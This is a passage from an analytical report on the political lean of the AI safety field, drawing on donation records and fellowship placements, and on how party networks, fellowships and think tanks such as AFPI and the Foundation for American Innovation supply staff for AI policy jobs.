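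About two thirds of the money went to two organisations that support both parties, Public First and AnthroPAC. Employees fund AnthroPAC, which planned from the start to donate to candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Only $105,000 went to a Republican group, and $100,000 of that came from the researcher Jan Leike, who gave the same amount to its Democratic counterpart. Excluding the money for organisations that support both parties, Republicans got about 6%.

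The donors on Anthropic's safety staff were mostly supporting a position on AI, so their donations don't show that 6% of the staff are Republicans. Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, another of the seven, led the effort to pass California's. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that both also received donations from people at Coefficient Giving and several AI safety nonprofits. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an essay by someone who gives almost entirely on the basis of AI safety, explains that such donors care less about a candidate's party than about the candidate's record on the issue. A donor like that would have given mostly to Democrats in 2026, whatever they thought about taxes or abortion.

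The same issue divided OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that 16 OpenAI employees gave $86,000 directly to Bores. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million to two networks of super PACs, one that supports Trump and one that favours light regulation of AI and spent heavily against Bores.

Technology workers in general also lean Democratic. Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, found that 15% of donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in an earlier midterm cycle. Transformer's 2026 tally for Google puts the Republican share at 7%, close to Anthropic's 6%. Both tallies cover only recipients connected with AI. Some of the lean in Anthropic's records therefore probably reflects the technology industry rather than AI safety.

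One rich donor can also change the result. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 this year to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC that is not in Transformer's tally. Adding his donation would triple the Republican share to about 18%, although a complete count would also include more donations to Democrats. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) notes that Brown's few earlier donations did not go to Republicans, and that the change came as Anthropic was trying to improve relations with the Trump administration.

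The largest figures in circulation are almost no evidence of how staff lean politically. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* added up donations by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and by its board members and investors. Amodei gave about $214,000, roughly 0.1% of the total. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, gave $38 million to a single super PAC supporting Kamala Harris.

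The Bull Moose Project reached an even larger total, $611 million, and said that 99.8% of it went to Democrats. That total also included donations from outside billionaires, among them Moskovitz and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. But Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, applied the same 99.8% to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. A few people who each give tens of millions of dollars will determine the percentage in any total that includes them, regardless of how the staff vote.

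Donation records are least useful for judging the politics of people who work on AI policy, because anyone who hopes to work in government has a good reason not to donate. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* warns that people have accidentally ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs with donations of less than $10, which online fundraising platforms often disclose. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* advises many people not to donate to politics at all, and advises some who would otherwise give at least $10,000 to give only to Republicans. People who follow this advice will have either no donation record or one that misrepresents their politics.

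### Which offices fellows work in

Fellowship placements are easier to count, but they are only loosely related to the fellows' own politics. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. These 15 were a small share of Horizon's fellows, many of whom went to agencies or think tanks. TechCongress's 2025 cohort had seven fellows with each party, counting committee fellows by whether they joined majority or minority staff.

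A useful contrast is the American Political Science Association (APSA) congressional fellowship, which is not about AI. Nineteen of its 2025–26 fellows went to individual members' offices, and 17 of those members were Democrats. The two Republicans were Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina and James Moylan, Guam's delegate to the House. Another eight fellows went to committees, but APSA does not say which party's staff they joined.

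To see whether chance could explain these results, suppose that each fellow was equally likely to join either party and that no fellow's placement affected another's. Each placement is then like a coin toss. Nineteen tosses can come out in 2<sup>19</sup> = 524,288 equally likely ways. The number of ways to get 17, 18 or 19 Democrats is

171 + 19 + 1 = 191.

The probability of at least 17 Democrats is therefore 191/524,288, or about one in 2,700. Chance alone almost certainly doesn't explain why so many of APSA's fellows went to Democratic offices.

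By the same calculation, 15 coin tosses would produce nine or more Republicans about 30% of the time (9,949 of 32,768 possible outcomes), so Horizon's placements are consistent with an even split. But 15 placements are too few to show that the split is even, because they are also consistent with a process that sends anywhere from about 32% to 84% of fellows to Republicans. The test isn't useful for TechCongress, because its policy is to split placements equally.

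None of this shows how any fellow votes, because a Democrat can work for a Republican and vice versa. The APSA result rules out an equal chance of placement with either party, but it doesn't explain the imbalance. The fellows may have preferred Democrats, or Democratic offices may have been more eager to have them.

The numbers are harder still to interpret because Horizon fellows choose which offices to approach. While Republicans controlled Congress, a left-leaning fellow might have approached their offices mainly to influence legislation, or avoided them to work with like-minded colleagues. If Horizon's fellows favour Democratic offices in 2027, after Democrats take over both chambers, the programme could appear to have moved left even if nobody's politics had changed.

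TechCongress made seven Republican and seven Democratic placements in 2025, but these did not necessarily carry equal influence. Four of the Republican placements were with majority committee staff, who control the agenda. Only two of the Democratic placements were with committees, both on the minority side.

The simplest way to learn fellows' politics would be to ask them. A programme could put the EA Survey's question on politics to each new cohort anonymously and publish only totals combined over several years, so that nobody could identify an individual's answer. This would cost almost nothing and give critics better evidence than any count of offices.

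### Why the field leans left

Age explains little of the leftward lean. The median respondent to the 2024 EA Survey was 31, and most of AE Studio's alignment researchers were under 30. But among Americans under 30, the left leads the right by only 28% to 21%, according to YouGov. Education also makes only a modest difference. Among Americans with postgraduate degrees, about 36% call themselves liberal and 27% conservative. A group that was both young and highly educated might lean left by two or three to one, far below the 37 to 1 among American effective altruists in 2022.

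Elite universities may also contribute to the field's left lean, since they lean further left than other universities. But they cannot be the main cause, because only about 30% of the EA Survey respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

Conservatives are also less likely to come across effective altruism. About twice as many Democrats as Republicans have heard of it. Together with age and education, this difference might produce a ratio of very roughly five to one. That would still leave most of the imbalance unexplained.

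Self-selection probably accounts for much of the rest. Effective altruists argue that people should give as much weight to strangers abroad as to their neighbours, and often that they should care about animals as well. Nearly half of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey were vegan or vegetarian. Many conservatives believe they owe more to their family, church and country than to everyone else, and may reasonably decide the movement is not for them.

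That is a reason to avoid effective altruism, but not to ignore AI. If advanced AI killed everyone, it would kill one's own family too, and Republican voters are about as worried about AI as Democratic ones. The lean therefore seems to come more from where the AI safety field recruited than from the subject itself, which suggests that there are plenty of conservatives to recruit outside the usual networks.

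Once a field leans heavily one way, it tends to stay that way. Suppose that 4.5% of the people in it were on the right and that organisations hired from it at random. About 40% of organisations with 20 staff would have nobody on the right, and most of the others would have one or two. Many conservatives would rather not be the only one in their office, even if their colleagues were friendly.

Conservatives may also leave sooner. The EA Survey could not match 85% of its right-leaning respondents from 2022 to anyone in the 2024 survey, compared with 75% of the left-leaning ones. Some may have left the movement, but others may have skipped the survey or used a different email address. The evidence is also weak because the right-leaning group started with only 79 people.

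Deliberate exclusion is the most serious explanation and the hardest to assess. Buzzetti alleges that effective altruist groups have "blocked the hiring of Republicans", but his announcement gives no example of an applicant they turned away. Some people on the right of the movement argue more carefully that if the imbalance were one of race or sex, many of their colleagues would treat it as a sign of discrimination. That challenge is fair, but an imbalance alone cannot show whether employers rejected conservatives or few applied.

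An employer can also keep conservatives out without meaning to. An organisation that advertises on the EA Forum and asks its staff to recommend friends will get few conservative applicants.

Researchers could test whether employers deliberately exclude conservatives by sending them pairs of nearly identical applications, one mentioning an internship with a Republican senator and the other an internship with a Democrat, and comparing the replies. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI safety organisations. The results would help donors decide what to fund. If conservatives rarely apply, advertising jobs more widely should help, but if employers are turning them down, wider advertising would mostly lead to more rejections.

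## How party networks fill government jobs

The field's left lean matters more for some government jobs than for others. Career agencies hire on merit and mostly don't ask about politics. Members of Congress and presidents want staff who will carry out their agenda, and they look mainly among people their allies know. An AI expert with no party connections can therefore do well at a career agency but fail to get a job in a congressional office or a political appointment.

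### From intern to legislative director

Congress has no central personnel department. The House alone has several hundred separate employers, with about 10,000 staff in total, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Positions with Members and Committees*. Each employer can dismiss its staff at will. The usual rules against discrimination apply, but the Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 lets an office consider an applicant's party and political compatibility.

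A typical career on a congressional staff starts with an internship. The next job is usually staff assistant, who answers phones and greets visitors, followed by legislative correspondent, who drafts replies to voters' letters. Legislative assistants handle particular policy areas and report to a legislative director. LegiStorm (2026), a company that tracks congressional staff, puts median pay at about $54,000 for a House staff assistant and $161,000 for a Senate legislative director. Few people with a doctorate in machine learning want to start in the most junior jobs, so fellowships that let them skip the first two or three steps are valuable.

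Politics affects hiring from the beginning, and Congress is open about it. The Senate Employment Office advises applicants to consider their "state ties and political preference", because hiring managers often want people who share the senator's political and ideological interests. Growing up in the senator's state helps most with entry-level jobs.

Personal recommendations matter because offices get far more applications than they can read. Roll Call's *How to Land a Job Working for a New Member of Congress* (2014) warned applicants that their résumés would join a pile of thousands. A new member's busy chief of staff takes shortcuts, such as asking colleagues who campaigned for the member or represent the same state for names. Those colleagues nearly always belong to the member's party.

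Campaign work can also lead to a government job. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF NEWS*, a newsletter that lists staff moves, mentions someone who went from the campaign of Jake Ellzey, a Texas Republican, to a legislative assistant's job in his House office. Another person worked on Democratic Senator Jon Tester's losing 2024 campaign and then joined the staff of Patty Murray, also a Democrat. Campaign workers have shown some commitment to the party, and their colleagues can vouch for how they behave under pressure.

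After a few years, an aide's past employers usually show which party they belong to. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, recently advertised for a legislative assistant with at least three years' experience in Congress. Most people who meet that requirement will have spent those years working for one party, even though the requirement doesn't mention politics. Many aides also rise within a single office. HillFaith reported that Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, had promoted his senior legislative assistant to legislative director.

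Committees are somewhat easier to join from outside. They employ lawyers (counsels) and subject specialists (professional staff members). The Republican majority on the House Natural Resources Committee recently sought a counsel with a law degree and only a year or two of relevant experience in Congress, the administration or the private sector. An AI specialist from a law firm or a company might get a job like that without having worked for a member first. But the chair controls hiring. The House Appropriations Committee, for example, gives its chair the power to appoint its staff, and a chair has little reason to pick someone whose loyalties are in doubt.

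### Job banks and referrals on the right

The House runs separate Democratic and Republican résumé banks for people who want to work for the members elected in November, according to its *New Member Resume Bank*. The Senate Employment Office's *Congressional Employment Resources* lists several more that belong to groups within the parties, including the Republican Study Committee, a large group of conservative House members, and the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats.

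The Heritage Foundation runs a job bank that covers much more of the conservative movement. It lists the openings with McCormick and the Natural Resources Committee, alongside jobs at Turning Point USA, religious liberty law firms and Heritage itself. One job is with an employer identified only as "A Conservative U.S. Senator". Anyone can read the page, so it gives conservatives little advantage in finding vacancies. It probably helps them more by showing how many conservative employers there are. Someone who loses a job in Congress can move to an advocacy group and come back later without leaving the network.

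This network already supplies some technology staff. HillFaith reported in 2026 that a new Purdue finance graduate had gone from an internship at the conservative Heritage Foundation's technology centre to a technology policy fellowship with John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China. The committee works on chip exports, among other things, so his office matters to AI policy.

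### American Moment and the Project 2025 database

American Moment is the clearest example of a group that selects and trains junior staff for their politics. Saurabh Sharma and two other young conservatives founded it in 2021, with J.D. Vance's support, after reading an article in which Vance argued that populist Republicans would achieve little without their own people in Washington. *The Conservative Boot Camp Training Gen-Z for Swamp Warfare*, a magazine profile from late 2023, describes how the group worked. Sharma said of its strategy, "The way you make senior staff is by making junior staff 10 years earlier."

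American Moment's summer fellowship placed people in three-month internships with Republican offices or friendly nonprofits and paid them $3,000 a month. Fellows learned how to write a policy memo, where to find jobs in the agencies and what to wear to an interview. If they got a job before the summer ended, they could take the rest of the money as a lump sum. The group also ran a 12-week course for other interns and junior aides, and held a party every three months. It held the parties because Sharma thought many populists left Washington after finding that everyone they met there disagreed with them.

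By the autumn of 2023 the group's leaders had vetted about 1,500 people who were ready to take junior or mid-level jobs in the next Republican administration, and they expected to have about 2,000 by the end of the year. The group wanted Republicans who also favoured protection for American industry, tight limits on immigration and a hard line on China. It was trying to displace the free-market conservatives who had trained earlier generations of staff. Josh Hawley and Jim Banks, two of the senators most active on AI, took its interns.

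In April 2023, American Moment helped Heritage launch Project 2025, a $22 million initiative to build a personnel database for every level of a Republican administration. Project 2025 became better known for its book of policy proposals, which Democrats used against Trump in the 2024 campaign. Trump disowned the project, but after winning he gave senior jobs to several contributors, including Russell Vought, who became his budget director. Sharma joined the White House personnel office. It is unclear how many people got jobs through either database, so the careers of a few leaders are better evidence of the networks' influence than the size of the databases.

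Neither list was designed to find AI experts. American Moment particularly wanted people who had not been to elite universities, and some of its fellows had no degree. It could supply an office with someone loyal who understood how Congress works, but that person would have to learn about AI elsewhere, perhaps in a course like the Foundation for American Innovation's.

### The Democratic equivalents

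Democrats have their own job boards and some fellowships that are explicitly tied to a faction. In August 2025 House Democrats circulated a list of programmes that could supply their offices with staff. One of them, the ReNew Democracy Foundation's fellowship, pays for five people a year, who must work for members of the New Democrat Coalition for nine months. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation and the Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute have larger programmes. Both are charities rather than party bodies, but they grew out of caucuses whose members are Democrats. The list also included TechCongress, which serves both parties.

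Democrats don't seem to have a database as large and as selective about ideology as American Moment's. They probably have less need for one. Young graduates in Washington lean left, so a Democratic office can usually find suitable people among its ordinary applicants.

In 2025, Democratic offices in Congress had far more applicants than openings. Democrats had just lost the White House and the Senate, and the new administration was dismissing federal employees. An aide to a newly elected Senate Democrat told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that the office had received hundreds of applications for a few openings. An aide to another Democratic senator said that office's applicants included people with White House experience. A former aide to Kamala Harris's campaign had applied for 70 jobs, 25 of them in Congress, without success. An AI researcher with no record in the party would have been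 competing against applicants like these.

### How a political appointee gets the job

Candidates for appointed posts usually need a sponsor, such as a cabinet secretary, a member of Congress, a donor, a think tank or someone from the campaign. The Presidential Personnel Office, the White House office that recruits, screens and manages appointees, decides whether to pursue the sponsor's recommendation. It normally agrees on a candidate with the agency concerned. The candidate then completes financial disclosures and a background check, and the most senior posts also require Senate approval. A cabinet secretary may be unable to hire a particular AI expert if the personnel office objects.

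All presidents reward allies with government jobs, and asking applicants about their party is common. But Trump's staff looked further into candidates' political histories because his positions differ so much from older Republican ones that party membership is not a reliable sign of commitment to his agenda, according to a January 2025 Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado.

Trump's staff ask job candidates about Trump himself. *Trump Team Tests Job Seekers by Asking Who Won the 2020 Election* (Bloomberg Law, March 2025) reported that interviewers also asked candidates to name their favourite Trump executive order and a Trump policy they disagreed with. Candidates for top intelligence and law enforcement posts faced yes-or-no questions, including whether the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 was "an inside job" (Nakashima and Strobel, *US Intelligence, Law Enforcement Candidates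 Face Trump Loyalty Test*). The practice began in Trump's first term. In 2020 the personnel office spent weeks interviewing existing appointees, partly to decide whom to keep for a second term, according to Fortune (2025).

These questions could exclude a lifelong Republican who knows a great deal about AI but says that Biden won in 2020. They can also let in people who used to support Democrats. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI czar, gave money to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, but in 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his home in San Francisco. Very few technical experts could make up for an awkward donation record by hosting a fundraiser.

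The personnel office has had many posts to fill. By July 2026, Senate-confirmed appointees were leaving in record numbers while Trump was making historically few nominations, according to figures from the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service reported in *Trump appointees confirmed by the Senate are exiting their jobs* (Newhouse, 2026). From January, nominees will also need Democratic votes, which gives the White House a reason to rely more on posts that don't require confirmation.

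The Trump administration has created a new category of political posts, called Schedule G, for appointees who work on policy and leave with the president. It had quietly begun hiring people into the category by October, according to *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026). This is probably bad news for someone outside the party's networks, because it makes the personnel office's opinion matter more and the Senate's less.

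### Turnover and party switching

Republican House offices had nearly 75% more staff turnover than Democratic ones in 2025, according to LegiStorm, and 78 of the 100 members with the highest turnover were Republicans. LegiStorm attributes much of the turnover to Republican members of Congress who took executive branch jobs after Trump's election. Some of their aides probably went with them. A few Republican members are probably also worse employers.

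The 2024 election seems to have made jobs easier to find for Republicans and harder to find for Democrats. Republicans could move up to jobs in the new administration and had more vacancies to fill in Congress, while experienced Democrats left the old administration and competed for a shrinking number of jobs. For a newcomer interested in AI, 2025 was a good year to look for work in a Republican office, if the office would trust them.

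Congressional aides can also become lobbyists and stay in their party's network. LegiStorm counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45% more than in 2024. They included 395 Republicans and 343 Democrats, so aides from both parties can readily find this work. But Republicans made up 71% of the people who moved from lobbying into government, as one would expect in a year when their party had many more good jobs to offer.

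There is less evidence about how often people switch sides. LegiStorm's figures show how many aides left, but not how many went on to work for the other party. There is better research on the executive branch. The economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees came and went with their party's president, but the researchers found no such cycle among career officials, many of whom were serving under a president of the other party at any given time.

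### When a committee changes hands

Suppose a House committee has 60 staff, and the majority employs two thirds of them. This split is realistic, since House leaders generally agree that the minority should get at least a third of committee staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Funding* (2025). If Democrats then take the majority from Republicans, the numbers change as follows.

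| | Republican staff | Democratic staff | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the election | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| After the change | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Difference | −20 | +20 | 0 |

Twenty jobs move from the Republicans to the Democrats, while the committee's total staff stays the same size. Half of the Republican staff have to leave, however good they are. The Democrats double their staff, but the 20 already there know the members and the subject, so they are likely to get the senior jobs, leaving the junior ones for outsiders. An expert who took a dull job with the minority two years earlier may now be drafting the bills.

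Far fewer staff know about AI. If one in 20 of the committee's staff works on it, the Republicans go from two AI staffers to one and the Democrats from one to two. One good candidate at the right time could double the Democrats' AI expertise, and losing one aide could halve the Republicans'.

### January 2027

The same calculation shows roughly how many jobs will change parties when the new Congress begins on 3 January. House committees had 1,170 staff in 2023 (Petersen, 2023, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*). If all of these jobs followed the two-to-one split, 390 would move to the Democrats. The true number will be somewhat lower because some committee staff are nonpartisan.

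Members' own offices account for more jobs than committees do. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and at least 260 this year, a gain of at least 45, and the average House office has 15 staff. Democrats also gained nine Senate seats. NOTUS reports that a Senate office has 20 to 25 people, but the Senate's roughly 5,000 staff work in 124 offices, an average of about 40 per office.

| Where the jobs are | Calculation | Jobs moving to Democrats |
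|---|---|---:|
| House committees | 1,170 ÷ 3 | 390 |
| House members' offices | 45 × 15 | 675 |
| Senators' offices | 9 × (20 to 40) | 180–360 |
| Total | | 1,245–1,425 |

This count leaves out Senate committees, ordinary turnover, and new members who replace someone from their own party. Many of the jobs it includes are in the members' home states. Far fewer of the jobs involve AI: about 75, if each of the 54 members' offices gives the subject to one aide and one in 20 of the committee jobs involves it. Most of those aides would also cover other subjects. Horizon alone was training and placing 35 fellows in 2026, so a single fellowship programme could make a noticeable difference.

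Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee were looking for counsels and professional staff the day after the election, according to Raw Story's *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout* (2026). The jobs covered both legislation and investigations, but the party's priority is to investigate the administration, and Macagnone (2026) writes in *Now hiring* that the main need is for lawyers. AI specialists may have to wait, or present themselves as able to investigate AI companies and the agencies that deal with them.

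They will also compete with former federal employees. *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reported on 30 November that lawmakers wanted former agency staff to apply because their experience could improve oversight. Some of these former staff, unlike a researcher from a technology company, will know AI policy from working in government.

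House committees may do a second round of hiring in the spring. They run on interim funding from 3 January until the end of March, and in 2025 the House did not approve their two-year budgets until 24 March. A chair who is unsure of the budget may fill the most urgent jobs first.

At least a thousand people on the Republican side may soon be looking for work. The Foundation for American Innovation's first two cohorts included three people at the Senate Commerce Committee, where Republicans are about to lose the majority. Some Republican aides who understand AI will probably move to the executive branch, which has vacancies, so the administration could gain expertise that Republicans in Congress lose.

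### Jobs open to people without a party record

Many jobs in AI policy don't require a party record. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, employs technologists and answers requests from both parties. The Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office also hire nonpartisan analysts. These agencies can't introduce bills, but members of both parties read their work.

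Career jobs in the agencies, such as those at NIST, are more common and often matter more for AI. But the Trump administration has made these jobs more political. In May 2025 it announced four essay questions for applicants to most federal jobs. One asked them to choose one or two of the president's executive orders or policy initiatives and "explain how you would help implement them if hired" (Bloomberg Tax, *Federal Job Seekers Will Be Quizzed on Trump's Executive Orders*).

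The government's personnel agency denied that this was a loyalty test. One of its officials argued that the law requires agency employees to follow the president's lawful orders and priorities, according to Axios' *Critics warn of loyalty test in new White House hiring guidelines* (2025). That is true of current employees, but an applicant can be willing to carry out lawful orders without having a favourite among them. After the environmental employees' group PEER filed a complaint, the agency agreed to tell applicants that their answers were optional and would not affect their scores.

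In November 2025, federal unions sued over the "loyalty question" in Trump administration hiring (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Federal Unions Sue Over 'Loyalty Question' in Trump Hiring*). A federal court blocked the question in September 2026 (Jones and Easley, 2026, *Trump Handed A Massive Loss That Crushes His Authoritarian Dreams*), so an AI scientist applying to NIST should now be able to avoid it.

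According to Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*, a 2026 executive order moved about 8,000 career jobs close to policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, which makes the officials who hold them much easier to dismiss. These jobs are a tiny share of the federal workforce, but an official who helps to write AI policy is more likely to hold one than an official who tests models. People without a party record can still get these jobs, though they may find it harder to keep them after giving unwelcome advice.

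### What a first job costs later

Nobody seems to have measured how much a job with one party reduces someone's chances of being hired by the other. The effect probably depends mostly on how senior and how combative the job was. Several years as a legislative director are harder to explain than a summer internship, because a legislative director helps a politician beat the other side. Aides can't easily hide this history either, since both chambers of Congress publish what they pay their staff and companies such as LegiStorm make the records searchable.

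The subject of someone's past work also affects who will hire them. An aide who spent two years on chip exports for a Democrat could be useful to a Republican China hawk. A lawyer who spends 2027 investigating the White House's dealings with AI companies probably won't get a job there before 2029. Trump has already called the Democrats' plans to investigate his administration "extortion at the highest level". Democrats are likely to be just as wary of someone who told Trump's interviewers that Trump won the 2020 election.

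Fellowships reduce people's dependence on party networks but don't end it. Two Horizon fellows might have the same politics and training, but one works for Jim Banks and the other for Elizabeth Warren. After a year, each would have a reference from a senator and friends in that senator's party. A Republican committee would probably interview the first and ignore the second. The senator's party may largely determine who hires each fellow next, even though it was poor evidence of what either believed when they arrived.

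Fellows with no firm party loyalty have good reason to consider the host's party before applying. The safest choice for someone who wants to advise both parties is a career agency or an office like the Government Accountability Office. But people who spend ten years there may find that no one in either party's networks knows them well enough to recommend them for a political job.

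## Think tanks as a reserve of officials

Nearly all appointed officials lose their jobs when the other party wins the White House. Some go to companies, law firms or universities. Others go to think tanks, where they can keep working on the same subject, publish proposals and stay in touch with members of Congress until their party wins again. People in Washington call this reserve a bench. *Devaluing the Think Tank* (Troy, 2012) describes the think tanks that employ these people as "governments-in-waiting".

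A party returning to power needs people to appoint and plans within weeks, and think tanks try to have both ready. In *Think Tanks and U.S. Foreign Policy*, Haass (2002) listed five main benefits that think tanks offered policymakers, one of which was providing experts who could serve in government. Haass had moved from the Brookings Institution to the State Department the year before.

### From Heritage to the Center for a New American Security

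The best-known version of the model began at a Heritage Foundation board meeting in 1979. According to Heritage co-founder Feulner in *Onward!*, two members who had served in earlier administrations complained that nobody had given them a practical plan when they arrived. Career civil servants and holdovers from the previous administration had briefed them instead.

Heritage responded with *Mandate for Leadership*, a plan for the whole executive branch with more than 2,000 recommendations. *Power, Visibility Come To Heritage Foundation* (White, 1981) reports that the plan cost $100,000 and had 250 contributors. Some already worked in government. Ronald Docksai, who wrote the education section, was an aide to Senator Orrin Hatch and planned it with ten colleagues from Congress. Heritage could therefore prepare for a change of government without employing hundreds of experts. Feulner told White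 that if Ronald Reagan had lost, Heritage would just have had to absorb the cost.

After Reagan won, 14 Heritage staff joined his transition teams. A Heritage vice president worked temporarily in the White House personnel office, helping to recruit candidates. Heritage also sent in résumés, including those of several of the book's authors. Its editor, Charles Heatherly, became executive secretary to the education secretary, according to Education Week (1981).

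The book's effect on policy is harder to judge. Feulner writes that Reagan carried out almost half of the recommendations in his first year. Troy puts the figure above 60% by the end of his second term, and the Heritage Foundation's *Reagan and Heritage* reaches nearly two thirds by including recommendations the administration only attempted. Reagan would have cut taxes without the book, and he never carried out the Docksai group's aim of abolishing the Education Department.

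Democrats built smaller think tanks of this kind. The Progressive Policy Institute, which a centrist Democratic group founded in 1989, typically had fewer than ten scholars. But the institute and its founding group supplied Bill Clinton with at least four officials, including Bruce Reed. AI policy is a small field and may not need a much larger pool of potential officials.

When Clinton's officials lost their jobs in 2001, Ken Baer, a former speechwriter for Al Gore, warned that the left had no "farm system for its displaced wonks" and would lose them to well-paid corporate jobs. Troy attributes the founding of the Center for American Progress in 2003 to worries like these. Its founder, John Podesta, had been Clinton's chief of staff and later co-chaired Barack Obama's transition. Baer got a job in Obama's budget office. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who had both worked in Clinton's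 Pentagon, founded CNAS in 2007. Two years later, Flournoy was running policy at the Pentagon and Campbell was running East Asian affairs at the State Department.

Other groups of potential officials broke up before their party regained the presidency. After losing the White House in 1992, Republicans started the Project for the Republican Future, which helped organise opposition to Clinton's health care plan. It closed in 1995 when its founder left to start a magazine, six years before the next Republican president took office.

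### The America First Policy Institute

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) started less than three months after Trump left office in 2021, with 40 staff and a first-year budget of $20 million, according to The Hill's *Trump alumni launch America First Policy Institute*. People in Washington called it Trump's "cabinet in waiting". ABC News' *How Trump's 'cabinet in waiting' has lived up to its reputation* (2025) used appointees' financial disclosure forms to show that the nickname was accurate.

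No official body counts appointees by think tank, so the totals come from interested parties. In May 2025 AFPI said that the new administration had hired 73 of its alumni, according to Wikipedia's *America First Policy Institute*. *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, by GPAHE, an advocacy group that opposes the far right, found 27 from AFPI and eight from Heritage. GPAHE's figure for AFPI seems to cover only senior posts. GPAHE also found that at least 27 people from AFPI had served in Trump's first administration, so the institute was keeping experienced officials together as well as finding new ones.

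Even 73 people would fill less than 2% of the about 4,000 appointed posts. But they included Pam Bondi, who became attorney general, and several other cabinet members.

Preparation seems to have helped Trump most at the beginning. Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026) gives some of the credit for his quick start to AFPI, Heritage and the Center for Renewing America. He announced 163 appointments during the transition, up from 72 eight years earlier, and made 289 nominations in the first quarter of 2025. He made only 165 in the rest of the year, and withdrew 54 nominations in all. Nominations may have slowed because the administration ran out of prepared names, though Brookings did not test this. The withdrawals suggest that some candidates were poorly vetted.

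Think tanks that supply officials to an administration lose their own staff. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) had to replace its leaders in early 2025, according to E&E News' *Trump-aligned think tank announces new roster for 2nd term*. It hired more veterans of Trump's first term and began to present itself as a training ground for future officials. Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025) describes a plan for the institute to outlast Trump. By June 2026, officials were also moving from the administration to AFPI. AFPI's *AFPI announces hiring of Todd Lyons, Chad Mizelle, and Sonny Joy Nelson* (2026) names a former acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement and a former chief of staff at the Justice Department.

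A think tank's reserve of potential officials is useful only to a president who wants to draw on it. During Trump's first term, most think tank experts had at most a modest presence in his inner circle, according to the Mulroney Institute (2020). Yet Feulner claims that Trump carried out 64% of Heritage's 2016 recommendations within a year. If that is roughly right, a president can use a think tank's plans without bringing many of its experts into his inner circle.

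### Who took AI posts after January 2025

Many of the people who moved from right-leaning think tanks into AI policy came from the Foundation for American Innovation. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a critical profile by a progressive watchdog, names six people connected with the foundation who served in the second Trump administration.

| Person | Role at the foundation | Government post |
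|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios | Board member | Director of the White House science office |
| Dean Ball | Non-resident senior fellow | Senior policy adviser on AI in the same office |
| Sophia Brown-Heidenreich | Director of the AI policy team | Senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Alexei Bulazel | Non-resident senior fellow | Senior director for cyber at the National Security Council |
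| Jon Askonas | Senior fellow | State Department policy planning staff |
| Seth Newkirk | Policy fellow | White House personnel office, then the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats |

Of the six, only Kratsios, Ball and Brown-Heidenreich had jobs clearly centered on AI. Some of the six also had fairly loose ties to the foundation. Non-resident fellows usually earn their living elsewhere, and Kratsios spent most of the Biden years at Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers. The foundation probably helped such people more through its contacts than through its salaries. Kratsios recruited Ball, for example. Two of Trump's main AI advisers in 2025, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, came from venture capital instead.

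Ball had started writing about AI policy only in early 2024, after a career mostly in management. He recalls in *Know Thyself* that Kratsios asked him to lead the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan. He joined in mid-April 2025 and left on 11 August, according to MeriTalk, less than three weeks after the plan came out. The Revolving Door Project also calls him the main architect of two executive orders, one on data centre permits and the other on American AI exports.

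He wrote that nobody had pushed him out. He doubted that he was the best person to put the plan into practice, thought he could do more for it from outside, and was about to become a father. His four months in government suggest that think tanks are a useful reserve of officials when an administration has a specific document to write, because it can bring in someone who has already worked out his views. His example is less encouraging for implementation, which takes years and suits a different sort of person.

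After leaving government, Ball held positions at the Foundation for American Innovation, AFPI and Heritage, among others. The foundation tracked how policy followed his advice, and noted in its mid-2026 update that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had testing agreements with all five leading American AI developers, as he had urged. This does not show that he caused the agreements, but his views evidently remained close to government policy.

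In July 2026 he moved again, to lead a new team at OpenAI. Ball writes in *That Untravell'd World* that the team will shape the company's policy on subjects including catastrophic risk and self-improving AI. He will also work on the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), and he remains a non-resident fellow at the foundation. The Revolving Door Project points out that OpenAI lobbies for federal preemption of state AI laws, a policy Ball has repeatedly supported. The job is unlikely to explain his general outlook, because he already fiercely opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but it gives him a financial interest in the subject.

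### Where Biden's AI officials went

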